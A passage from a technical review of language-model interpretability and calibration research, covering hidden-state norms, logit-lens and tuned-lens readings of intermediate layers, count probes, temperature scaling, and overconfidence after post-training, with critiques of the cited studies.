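Selecting by norm also failed on factual questions, lowering Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 28.8% to 26.8% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and from 46.1% to 44.3% on TruthfulQA. A general measure of answer confidence should help on these questions too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm reflects how much computation a model is doing, and that more computation helps on problems that need several steps but can be a sign of overthinking when the model only has to recall a fact.

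Two other methods from the paper use norm peaks to decide where to intervene. Running a layer again at a peak raised Qwen3-4B's AIME 2024 accuracy from 60% to 70%, and adding an earlier high-norm state raised it to 66.7%. Both methods lowered accuracy on NQ-Open to about 25%. The AIME gains suggest that norm peaks are useful places to add computation, which is different from measuring confidence.

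### How uncertain tokens can belong to correct answers

High norms mark uncertain tokens but also help to pick correct answers. These findings are compatible because the correlation with entropy is measured across tokens, while answer selection compares whole responses to the same question.

Suppose confident tokens have a norm of 200 and uncertain tokens a norm of 260. One response includes alternatives and checks, so 20% of its tokens are uncertain and its average norm is 212. Another goes straight to an answer, so only 5% of its tokens are uncertain and its average norm is 203. If responses like the first are right more often, lower token confidence goes with higher answer confidence. Choosing the response with the higher average norm would then improve accuracy, even though its norm is higher because more of its tokens are uncertain.

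This explanation is possible but unconfirmed. If it is right, correct responses to a question should have higher average entropy than incorrect responses to the same question. If they don't, the selection method must be using a part of the norm unrelated to entropy, or something else such as length. This is possible because a rank correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation in ranks unexplained.

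### Movement between neighbouring tokens

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measure how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next at the same layer. To compute their score, StALT, they give most weight at each token to the layers that changed the state most, then average over the response.

This score depends on the norms of the hidden states, though it is not itself a norm. If two neighbouring states both double in length and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them doubles. A high score can therefore result from longer states, larger changes of direction, or both.

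The table compares how well StALT, answer length and average entropy separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. Shorter answers and lower entropy count as signs of correctness:

| Model and benchmark | StALT | Answer length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
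| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

In the Qwen3 models, StALT usually predicts correctness better than entropy does, but often no better than token count. It is a weak predictor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Furuya and Tanimura controlled for length in one case, Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, and found that StALT still predicted correctness among answers of similar length.

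In these Qwen3 results, correct answers are shorter and have lower average entropy than wrong ones. This seems to be evidence against the idea that correct answers contain more uncertain tokens, and it makes the success of summed norms harder to explain. But AUROC here compares answers to different questions, and hard questions tend to produce long, uncertain and wrong answers. The pattern could reverse among several answers to the same question.

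One of their experiments shows how averages can mislead in this way. They gave Qwen3-4B growing portions of a worked solution in the prompt. StALT fell among both right and wrong answers. Yet its overall average recovered almost to the starting level once the prompt contained the full solution, because more answers were right and right answers have higher StALT.

In another experiment, Furuya and Tanimura trained the model on solutions to the problems it would be tested on. Accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. A measure of answer confidence should have risen with accuracy, so they have good reason to interpret StALT as a sign of internal reasoning instead.

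### Controls for a norm-based measure of confidence

A study that uses norm to measure confidence should compare states from the same layer, before the final normalisation, and report results for each layer separately. It should leave out the first token and any other tokens with massive activations. It should still control for position after removing these tokens, because in Qwen3-8B the difference in norm between responses with and without written reasoning grew later in the text.

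To control for token frequency and type, researchers can compare occurrences of the same token, such as one "but" with another. They should also account separately for the token the model has just read and the one it is about to predict, since the frequency of either could affect the norm. For whole answers, they should compare responses to the same question and hold length constant.

A result from one model family may not carry over to another because their architectures differ. The models tested should at least include some that use LayerNorm, some that use RMSNorm, and some that normalise each block's output, as Gemma does.

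The most important comparison is with entropy, which takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the output probabilities. Suppose norm has a correlation of 0.6 with entropy, and entropy has a correlation of −0.25 with correctness. Norm would then have a correlation of $0.6\cdot(-0.25)=-0.15$ with correctness even if it added no information beyond entropy. Norm is useful as a confidence score only if adding it to entropy and answer length improves the prediction of correctness.

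## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

A language model makes no prediction at its intermediate layers, so a norm measured there is hard to relate to one. The logit lens produces a prediction by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer's output. The results roughly show how an answer forms, but the top token and its probability can both be wrong, usually for different reasons.

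### What the lens computes

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 LessWrong post about GPT-2. To use it, you run a text through the model, save the hidden state at one position after each layer, and put each saved state through the output step as if it were the last one. This gives one distribution per layer, the last of which is the model's real output. In GPT-2 the distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final one, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

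They write the model's real logits in terms of the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and the sum $u_\ell$ of everything that later layers add to it:

$$z=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell+u_\ell)$$

The logit lens sets $u_\ell$ to zero, so it shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. This differs from what the model has computed by layer $\ell$.

There is some reason to expect the logit lens to work, because a component that points towards a token's row in the unembedding matrix stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. But the training loss depends only on the output after the last layer, so a model could hold its answer in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read, and move it into readable ones at the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this mismatch a critical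 limitation of the lens. It also points out that the method is correlational. A token can rank first at some layer without later layers using it.

The formulas for the lens in *LLM Microscope* (2025) and *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) omit the normalisation step, perhaps only for brevity. If the code omitted it too, predictions would sharpen with depth just because the state's norm grows, even if its direction never changed.

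### How the lens gets tokens and confidence wrong

The three-token example from earlier shows the errors separately. The rows are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (−1, 0, 0), and normalisation gives every state length 10. Suppose the last hidden state is (0.8, 0.6, 0), so the model's real output is 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. An earlier layer might hold the same content in several ways:

| State at the earlier layer | Difference from the last state | A / B / C from the lens |
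|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.2, 0) | Twice as long | 0.88 / 0.12 / 0.00 |
| (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | Rotated by 90 degrees | 0.00 / 0.88 / 0.12 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 1.73) | Larger component that no row reads | 0.73 / 0.27 / 0.00 |

A difference in overall length does not affect the logit lens's prediction. Rotation makes the lens predict the wrong token, with exactly the confidence the right token should have had. The extra third component leaves the token ranking correct but makes the prediction look less certain than it is.

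The lens can also overstate the model's confidence. If the state before the last layer is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the last layer adds 1.73 to the ignored third coordinate, as entropy neurons do, the lens gives A a probability of 0.88, while the model's output gives it 0.73. The assumption that the lens has the right "scale" therefore requires the ignored components to make up the same share of the state at every layer.

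A constant shift is another source of error. Suppose the later layers add (0, 0.5, 0) to every state, whatever the text. The state (0.8, 0.6, 0) then becomes (0.8, 1.1, 0), and the model predicts B with a probability of 0.90. The lens still predicts A, and it would underrate B in every text because it decodes the state before the later layers add the constant.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues measured the size of these systematic errors. They averaged each token's probability over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. A lens that was wrong on individual texts but right on average would score zero. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical predicted token only about a sixteenth of the average probability that the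 model's output gives it. For comparison, the divergence between the outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models is 0.0068 bits.

The lens also did badly in other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often just the last token the model had read.

The tuned lens corrects for this by transforming each state before the output step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell)=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

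The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation or stretching, and the vector $b_\ell$ supplies the average of what later layers add. They are included because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers, as the software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, explains.

Belrose and colleagues trained one matrix and one vector per layer while keeping the model frozen. Each matrix started as the identity, so training began from the plain logit lens. They trained each layer's correction to match the model's final distribution rather than the true next token, which removes the incentive to learn things the model doesn't express. The resulting predictions had much less bias and lower perplexity than the logit lens's in every model family tested, with up to 20 billion parameters. A correction trained at one layer also worked fairly well at neighbouring layers.

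"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests whether the lens and the model depend causally on the same directions. Removing the directions that most affected the lens from the model's hidden states also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output.

But confidence has a different meaning in the tuned lens. If the model's final token can't be predicted from an early state with a linear map plus a constant, training makes the lens spread its probability over the candidates. A flat prediction at layer 10 therefore means that the final output is hard to predict from that layer with such a map, though the model may still end up certain.

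With the tuned lens, the norm of the mid-layer state matters again. In the example with the constant shift, let $A_\ell$ be the identity and $b_\ell$ be (0, 0.5, 0), so the tuned lens correctly gives B a probability of 0.90. Doubling the state makes the constant smaller relative to it, and B's probability falls to 0.61. The plain lens's output would not change. The tuned lens is closer to the real network here, because later layers add updates of about the usual size to a longer state.

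### Corrections that use the model's own later layers

*HyperLens* (Lu, Fan and Xu, 2026) avoids training a correction by running the intermediate state through the model's last few layers before unembedding it. In an example from Qwen2.5-7B, the plain logit lens produced meaningful tokens only at the last layer. Running intermediate states through the last five layers produced readable text, including phrases such as "i am not sure".

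The method extends an idea from nostalgebraist, who tried keeping the last layer to make the logit lens work on GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues found that this helped only partly.

To measure how late in the layers a model's predictions become confident, Lu and colleagues add up one minus the new lens's confidence over the later layers. A higher total means that confidence came later. For Qwen2.5-7B, the total was 1.78 on easy programming tasks and 3.05 on hard ones. Across eight models, harder tasks had higher totals in almost all comparisons.

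The evidence is weaker than it looks because several choices favour the result. They picked the number of extra layers that gave the largest gap between easy and hard tasks in the main comparison. They also set the start of the "later layers" by scanning backwards from the end until confidence stopped falling, which guarantees that confidence rises with depth in those layers. Their proof that confidence rises assumes that late layers, on average, push the state towards higher confidence, which is close to assuming what they set out to prove.

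It is also unclear where the readable text comes from. A state from layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers goes straight into layer 24, which never receives such input in normal use. The last five layers might turn many kinds of input into fluent words, so feeding them shuffled or unrelated states would be a useful control.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, applied the plain lens to the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that answer letters emerged roughly two-thirds of the way through. This makes it risky to generalise about Qwen. Their task had only two possible answers, which may explain why their result differs from that of Lu and colleagues, who were reading open-ended text. The HyperLens formulas also omit the final normalisation, whose learned gain affects direction.

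The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the later layers with a single matrix. The matrix is the average, over a thousand prompts, of how a small change to a state at layer $\ell$ changes the last hidden state at the same position and all later ones:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

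This lens includes later positions, so it picks up words the model may use at some point, not only the next token. Its output is still mostly noise in the first third of the network.

Results from outside Anthropic are mixed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B. The LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the plain lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The plain lens first worked on the GPT-2 family, so those models may have had less drift to correct.

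### Overconfidence and late correction

*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) used the plain lens, with normalisation, to follow accuracy and calibration through four models. The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. At every layer, the paper compared the probability of the top token with how often that token was correct. Besides ECE, it reported maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence group.

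Phi-2 has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Its accuracy stayed near chance until layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell through the last layers, while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase, and found similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The pattern is clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rises more gradually, so the rise is harder to separate from the correction phase.

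Suppose a model gets 60% of answers right at every layer from 26 onwards, and its average confidence is 0.85 at layer 28 and 0.65 at the last layer. Its ECE must be at least 0.25 at layer 28, but could be as low as 0.05 at the last layer.

The overconfidence at layer 28 is in the lens's prediction, which the model never outputs. Later layers may correct it by lowering the logits of the top answer or by adding components that the matrix ignores. Either mechanism would matter for systems that save time by stopping at an early layer. Repeating the experiment with the tuned lens would show how much of the overconfidence remains after correcting for the format of the states.

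Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction behind the correction. They took the change that each of the last three layers made to the residual stream, scaled each change to length 1 and averaged them:

$$\hat c=\tfrac13\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{h_i-h_{i-1}}{\|h_i-h_{i-1}\|}$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat c$ to the residual stream lowered Phi-2's ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. The paper plots these drops but does not state their size in the main text. A direction computed from the humanities questions also helped on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. It did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2.

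This is weak evidence that the model has a dedicated direction for calibration. $\hat c$ is defined as the direction in which the last three layers move the state, so adding it earlier applies part of their update in advance. It could also act through the normalisation. A random vector would be nearly at right angles to every token row, so adding it would lower confidence much as an entropy neuron does. In an overconfident layer, this effect alone would improve ECE and leave most answers unchanged. The main text reports no comparison with a random vector of the same length.

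The calibration direction isn't confined to the effective null space, so the correction seems to involve more than entropy neurons. Joshi and colleagues also rebuilt the unembedding matrix without the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of its directions. Accuracy barely changed, and calibration got slightly better at some layers and slightly worse at others.

Singh and colleagues found the late correction in all nine combinations of three models and three collections of real and fake news. On one collection, Llama-3-8B ended with 87% accuracy and an ECE of only 0.016. On versions of the articles in which fake news imitated reputable newspapers and real news imitated tabloids, final accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, while confidence stayed high and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. The late layers apparently make an adjustment that suits ordinary text but doesn't depend on whether a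 particular answer is right, and it fails when the usual cues are misleading.

*The Alignment Paradox* traced 500 errors and 500 correct answers per model, all selected because the model was confident in them. In post-trained models, the gap between the two highest logits grew sharply in the last two to four layers and pushed the top probability to at least 0.95, whether or not the answer was right. This seems to be the opposite of a late correction, but the selection made high final confidence inevitable. Singh and colleagues also used post-trained models, and saw the correction when they included all answers.

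The same study found that entropy at layer 16 was 2.7 standard deviations lower in post-trained models than in base models. Since this is a plain logit lens reading from the middle of the network, post-training could have changed the share of ignored components there rather than how settled the answer was.

### Whether right and wrong answers follow different paths

If a model needed more layers to reach an answer when its uncertainty was high, the lens might show this before the final layer. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) looked for such a difference in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. At each layer, they applied softmax to the logits of the answer letters only and averaged the resulting probabilities separately for right and wrong answers.

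The average probabilities for right and wrong answers rose abruptly at the same layers and followed similar paths, except that wrong answers had somewhat lower probability after the jump. Kim and colleagues also recorded the layer from which the final answer remained the top prediction. This layer tended to be slightly later for wrong answers. Of the 85 correlations in their table, 81 are positive and 27 are above 0.3, and the largest is 0.48. (They write that 80% are below 0.3, but the figure from their table is 68%.) In two of the five models, the delay was significantly larger on datasets where the model did better.

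They use wrong answers as a stand-in for uncertain ones, which mixes in confident wrong answers. Grouping the questions by final entropy would test the effect of uncertainty more directly.

This result can be reconciled with the late correction phase because Joshi and colleagues compared average confidence with average accuracy, whereas Kim and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones. If the last layers lower confidence by a similar amount for both kinds of answer, calibration improves and the two paths still look alike. The tuned lens would also hide much of a temporary rise in confidence, because its training target at every layer is the final output.

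### Counts that a probe can read and the model can't output

Counting is the clearest case of a property that is present in the hidden state but doesn't show up in the logit lens. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short passages and questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" The true count was 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12, each equally often. A linear probe on the hidden state predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.997. For these six values, that means a typical error of about 0.2, so rounding to the nearest whole number would nearly always give the right answer.

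The probe's input was the average of the hidden states at the words being counted. On the same averages, the plain lens gave the correct number at most 23.4% of the time, at layer 21. Always guessing the same number would have been correct 16.7% of the time. At the last token of the prompt, from which the model has to answer, lens accuracy peaked at 41.6% at layer 26 and fell to 38.6% by the final layer.

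This could be a failure of the lens at layer 21 or 26, but not at the last layer, where the lens is the model's own output step. A probe could still read the count there with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A correction like that of the tuned lens doesn't help either. Garcia fitted a linear map plus a constant from each layer to the last hidden state, and the digits decoded from its output were no better than chance. The map can only approximate the last hidden state, from which the output step already fails to decode the count.

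In principle the output step could turn a count into the right digit. If the state contains the count $c$ along some direction, the logit of digit $k$ could be

$$z_k=s\left(kc-\tfrac12k^2\right)$$

for some positive $s$. This is largest for the digit closest to $c$. With $c=3$ and $s=1$, the digits 2, 3 and 4 get logits of 4, 4.5 and 4. But the row for each digit would need a component along the count direction that grows with $k$. If all those components are close to zero, a change in the count can't change which digit wins.

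Garcia found that the cosines between the count probe's direction and the digit rows are close to zero. In one comparison, their average absolute value was 0.035, while a probe for the token the model was about to predict reached 0.115. In the main measurement, the cosine was at most 0.032 at every layer and averaged 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions.

A low cosine between a probe and a token row does not by itself show that the token's logit is unrelated to the count. Suppose the state is $(c+n,\,n)$, where $c$ is the count and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), which cancel the noise. A token row of (1, 1) is at right angles to this probe, yet its logit, $c+2n$, still rises with the count. Garcia partly addresses this objection by using the difference between the average states for different counts, which keeps the signal while the noise averages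 out. This difference had a cosine of 0.038, about three times the random value but still small.

The high $R^2$ may also overstate how well the model represents the count. It was already 0.977 at layer 0, before the model could have done much counting, so the probe may rely partly on features of the template that vary with the count. Probes trained on natural-language and synthetic prompts had nearly orthogonal directions (cosine 0.114). Randomly reassigning the counts reduced $R^2$ to about zero, which rules out memorisation by the probe but not reliance on template features.

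*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) proposes a different explanation for character counting, in which the network suppresses a correct answer that was readable in earlier layers. Suppression can't explain much of the result in Garcia's last-token test, because lens accuracy fell by only three points after its peak.

### Why training might leave the digit rows misaligned

Garcia's explanation starts from how training changes a token's row. After each example, the row of token $t$ moves in proportion to

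$$(y_t-p_t)\,h$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if $t$ was the next token and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave it. The row for "3" therefore moves towards the states that come before a "3". Most of these occur in dates, numbered lists and similar contexts, where the state contains no relevant count. Counting questions are too rare to pull the row towards the count direction.

An experiment by Garcia supports the view that digits need to occur in counting contexts for their rows to align with the count direction, and that seeing more digits isn't enough. Training only the digit rows on sums such as "3+4=7" for 3,000 steps raised their cosine with the count direction by just 0.0009. Training them on counting questions raised it from 0.0074 to 0.0280, and accuracy reached 51.5%.

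Garcia goes further, claiming that a row at right angles to the count direction no longer receives any gradient updates along it, which would make the misalignment stable. This is too strong, because $(1-p_t)h$ still has a component along the count direction when the model gets a counting question wrong, so these updates are rare but not absent. Garcia also leaves out the earlier layers, which are trained on the same loss and could learn to encode the count along directions the digit rows already respond to.

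### What the repairs fixed

Garcia tried to repair the mismatch from both sides. One repair retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, a total of 36,864 numbers. The other left those rows alone and used LoRA, a method that trains small additions to existing weights, to adjust the attention layers:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correct when only digits can win | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
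| Original | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Attention adjusted with LoRA | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The 83.1% averages runs with a mix of counting and addition tasks. With counting passages alone, the result was 94.5% to 97%. After the adjustment, the lens's accuracy at the last layer rose from 9.3% to 71.8%, so the attention layers had learned to put the count where the digit rows could read it.

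A simpler change, tripling the length of the digit rows, separates the roles of row norm and direction. These rows have a norm of 1.46, below the vocabulary average of 1.64. Tripling their length raised accuracy over all tokens from 0% to 26.5%, nearly the 26.8% that the model achieved when only digits were allowed as predictions. Longer rows let digits score higher than spaces and line breaks, but multiplying all nine rows by the same factor can't change which digit scores highest.

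The retrained rows fail in free text because of how the model starts its answers, not because of geometry. It tends to begin with words such as "Let's see", and changing nine rows doesn't stop it. These opening words also affect what the lens can show at the end of the prompt. In one run, adjusting only the feed-forward blocks produced 96% correct answers in free text, although the correct digit ranked 3,384th at that position. The model presumably wrote something else before the digit.

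For the same reason, these figures underestimate how well the original model counts. In chat format, it gave the right digit as its first token only 22% of the time, but it answered correctly 91% of the time when it could write out its reasoning first.

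## Whether output probabilities match how often the model is right

A model can give its answer far too high a probability even when the answer is right. One possible cause is that all its logits are too large by the same factor. If so, dividing them by that factor should make the probabilities match the model's accuracy.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling directly tests whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Researchers divide all of a trained model's logits by a temperature $T$, chosen to give the best-calibrated probabilities on a set of questions with known answers. They then use the same $T$ for every new question. In a model without output biases, this is the same as dividing the length of every normalised hidden vector by $T$, so the ranking of the answers stays the same.

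Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a logit gap of 4 on every question. Its confidence is 0.98, but it is right only 80% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.9 lowers its confidence to 0.80 and its ECE from 0.18 to almost zero, without changing any answer.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, report how much this helps on MMLU. They also developed a way to choose the temperature without known answers, using the model's better-calibrated base version as a guide:

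| Post-trained model | Original ECE | Temperature fitted to known answers | Temperature fitted to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

So most of the calibration error in these models comes from the scale of the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that, of all distributions with the required entropy, temperature scaling gives the one closest to the original.

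But the fitted temperature is the same for every text, so its success shows only that the logits are too large overall. Confident and unconfident predictions could still differ in more than scale.

The temperature that gives the best calibration varies widely between models. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate online content, it ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and using these temperatures cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Calibration also depends on how researchers score an answer of several tokens. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), one of two models was better calibrated when the score was the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the other was better calibrated when it was their average.

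### What one temperature can't repair

Temperature scaling can't fix a wrong answer. Suppose the wrong answer, "Sydney", has a logit 3 higher than the right one, "Canberra", and these are the only options, so the model gives Sydney a probability of 95%. Raising the temperature moves that towards 50% but never below it. It also lowers the model's confidence in answers that are right.

With two options, raising the temperature doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because questions with larger logit gaps still have higher confidence and AUROC stays the same. With three or more options, the ranking of questions by confidence can change. The logits (2, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.79 and the logits (1, 0, −10) give 0.73, but at a temperature of 4 these become 0.45 and 0.54. The effect seems to be small in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*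 (2025) found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model but did not improve how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Combining five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both.

A single temperature also fails if a model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. *PACT* (2026) trained models to fill in form fields with one token each. The models were underconfident on fields with many choices and long prompts compared with short yes-or-no fields. A temperature that depended on the input lowered average ECE from 10.8% to 7.9% for the paper's main method. But it was fitted on only 226 examples, so most of the gain probably came from the temperature's overall level rather than from how it varied with the input. The paper still describes a single temperature as a reasonable default.

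### Why base models should be calibrated over meanings

For single tokens, calibration follows from the training loss. If tokens to which a model assigns 70% probability are right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss. This adjustment is easy to learn, so long training on next-token prediction should produce it.

It is less obvious that models are calibrated when an answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the group's answer is right, so that answers with a 70% share are right 70% of the time.

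Their theory considers a simple adjustment to the model, which multiplies the probability of every response in the largest group by $e^\tau$ and then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. If the group's share was $p$, it becomes

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\tau}}{p\,e^{\tau}+1-p}$$

With $\tau=-0.44$, a share of 0.7 becomes 0.6. If answers with a share of 0.7 are right 60% of the time, this adjustment lowers the average loss on those questions by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, with $\tau$ depending only on $p$, can lower its loss.

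A language model has to make this adjustment one token at a time. The adjusted probability of the next token is proportional to its original probability times

$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

where $g$ is the chance that a response continuing with that token ends up in the largest group. If "Paris" as a first word always leads to the answer Paris, the adjustment multiplies its probability by 0.64. If "The" leads there 70% of the time, its factor is 0.75. A model can learn this only if it can estimate, before writing anything, how likely each final answer is. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

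The weak point in the theory is its assumption that a base model will have learned every adjustment that is easy for it to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only weaker versions of this. They also need the assumption to hold on each test dataset, not just on average over the training text.

### Tests with base models, instruction tuning and reasoning

One study covered over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered with a single word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Larger or more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated.

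The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on anything other than next-token loss, and many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In the clearest comparison, which used three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much less well calibrated. So instruction tuning need not harm calibration if it keeps the next-token loss.

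Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can make even a base model poorly calibrated. On a hard mathematics problem, the model can't predict its final answer from the question alone, so it can't learn the adjustment that would calibrate it. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of responses. If 60% of responses agree on the right answer and the rest are scattered among many wrong ones, semantic confidence is 0.6 even though the most common answer is right. The underconfidence applies to the most common answer and not to a single response, which would be right only 60% of the time.

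These two predictions are hard to refute because they are only that calibration can fail. A better test of the mechanism is whether models are better calibrated when they can predict their own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA additions to Qwen2.5 base models to immediately output the distribution of answers the model would eventually give. The better a model could do this for a given style of response, the better calibrated it was in that style. The test used one model family and one dataset, and reasoning differs from short answers in other ways that might also affect calibration.

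### Overconfidence after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template, the format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. They measured ECE on MMLU:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
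|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.13, and the template added another 0.03. Accuracy also rose at both steps. The last ECE figure for Gemma 3 4B is close to 0.42, which is what a model with its 58% accuracy would get if it were always certain.

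They also asked models how confident they were in an answer that appeared in either the assistant's message or the user's. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on how they asked, which they call an ownership bias. However, the test placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so most were answers the model wouldn't have chosen. Three out of four were also wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in general would improve calibration here, even if it didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

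Rewarding a model for correct answers encourages it to put all its probability on the most likely answer. Suppose that, given the information available to a model, A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Next-token loss is lowest when the model assigns A and B those probabilities. But sampling answers with those probabilities earns an average reward of $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, whereas always answering A earns 0.6. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks have a similar problem, because they give "I don't know" the same zero score as a wrong answer.

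Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as ECE restricted to groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper defines confidence as the product of all token probabilities in a response, but 0.88 would be implausibly high for a long solution. The figure is probably a per-token average, which would make it closer to token confidence than to answer confidence.

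They also offer a proof that the best strategy under such a reward is to put all probability on one correct response. That claim is too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward. The reward encourages certainty when the model can't tell which answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning can reward calibration as well as correctness. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while rewards based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome gave good calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) instead recommends supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. Ma, Wen and colleagues had the model state its confidence after its solution, and rewarded the solution and the stated confidence separately. Average expected calibration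 error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. This method calibrates the stated confidence but does not necessarily change how concentrated the token probabilities are.

Post-training can change a model's answers as well as the scale of its logits. Luo and colleagues used the logit lens to compare Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. When the two models gave the same answer, their predictions were similar through the layers, but the tuned model was more confident in the end. When they gave different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. Temperature scaling can correct the extra confidence in the first case, but it can't reverse a change to a worse answer.

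### The gap between two answer logits

A well-calibrated score could still be a mix of unrelated cues that matches accuracy by chance. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, a study led by Google DeepMind, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap between two answer logits behaves like a measure of the evidence for one answer over the other. Without output biases, this gap is the dot product of the normalised hidden vector and the difference between the two answers' rows in the output matrix.

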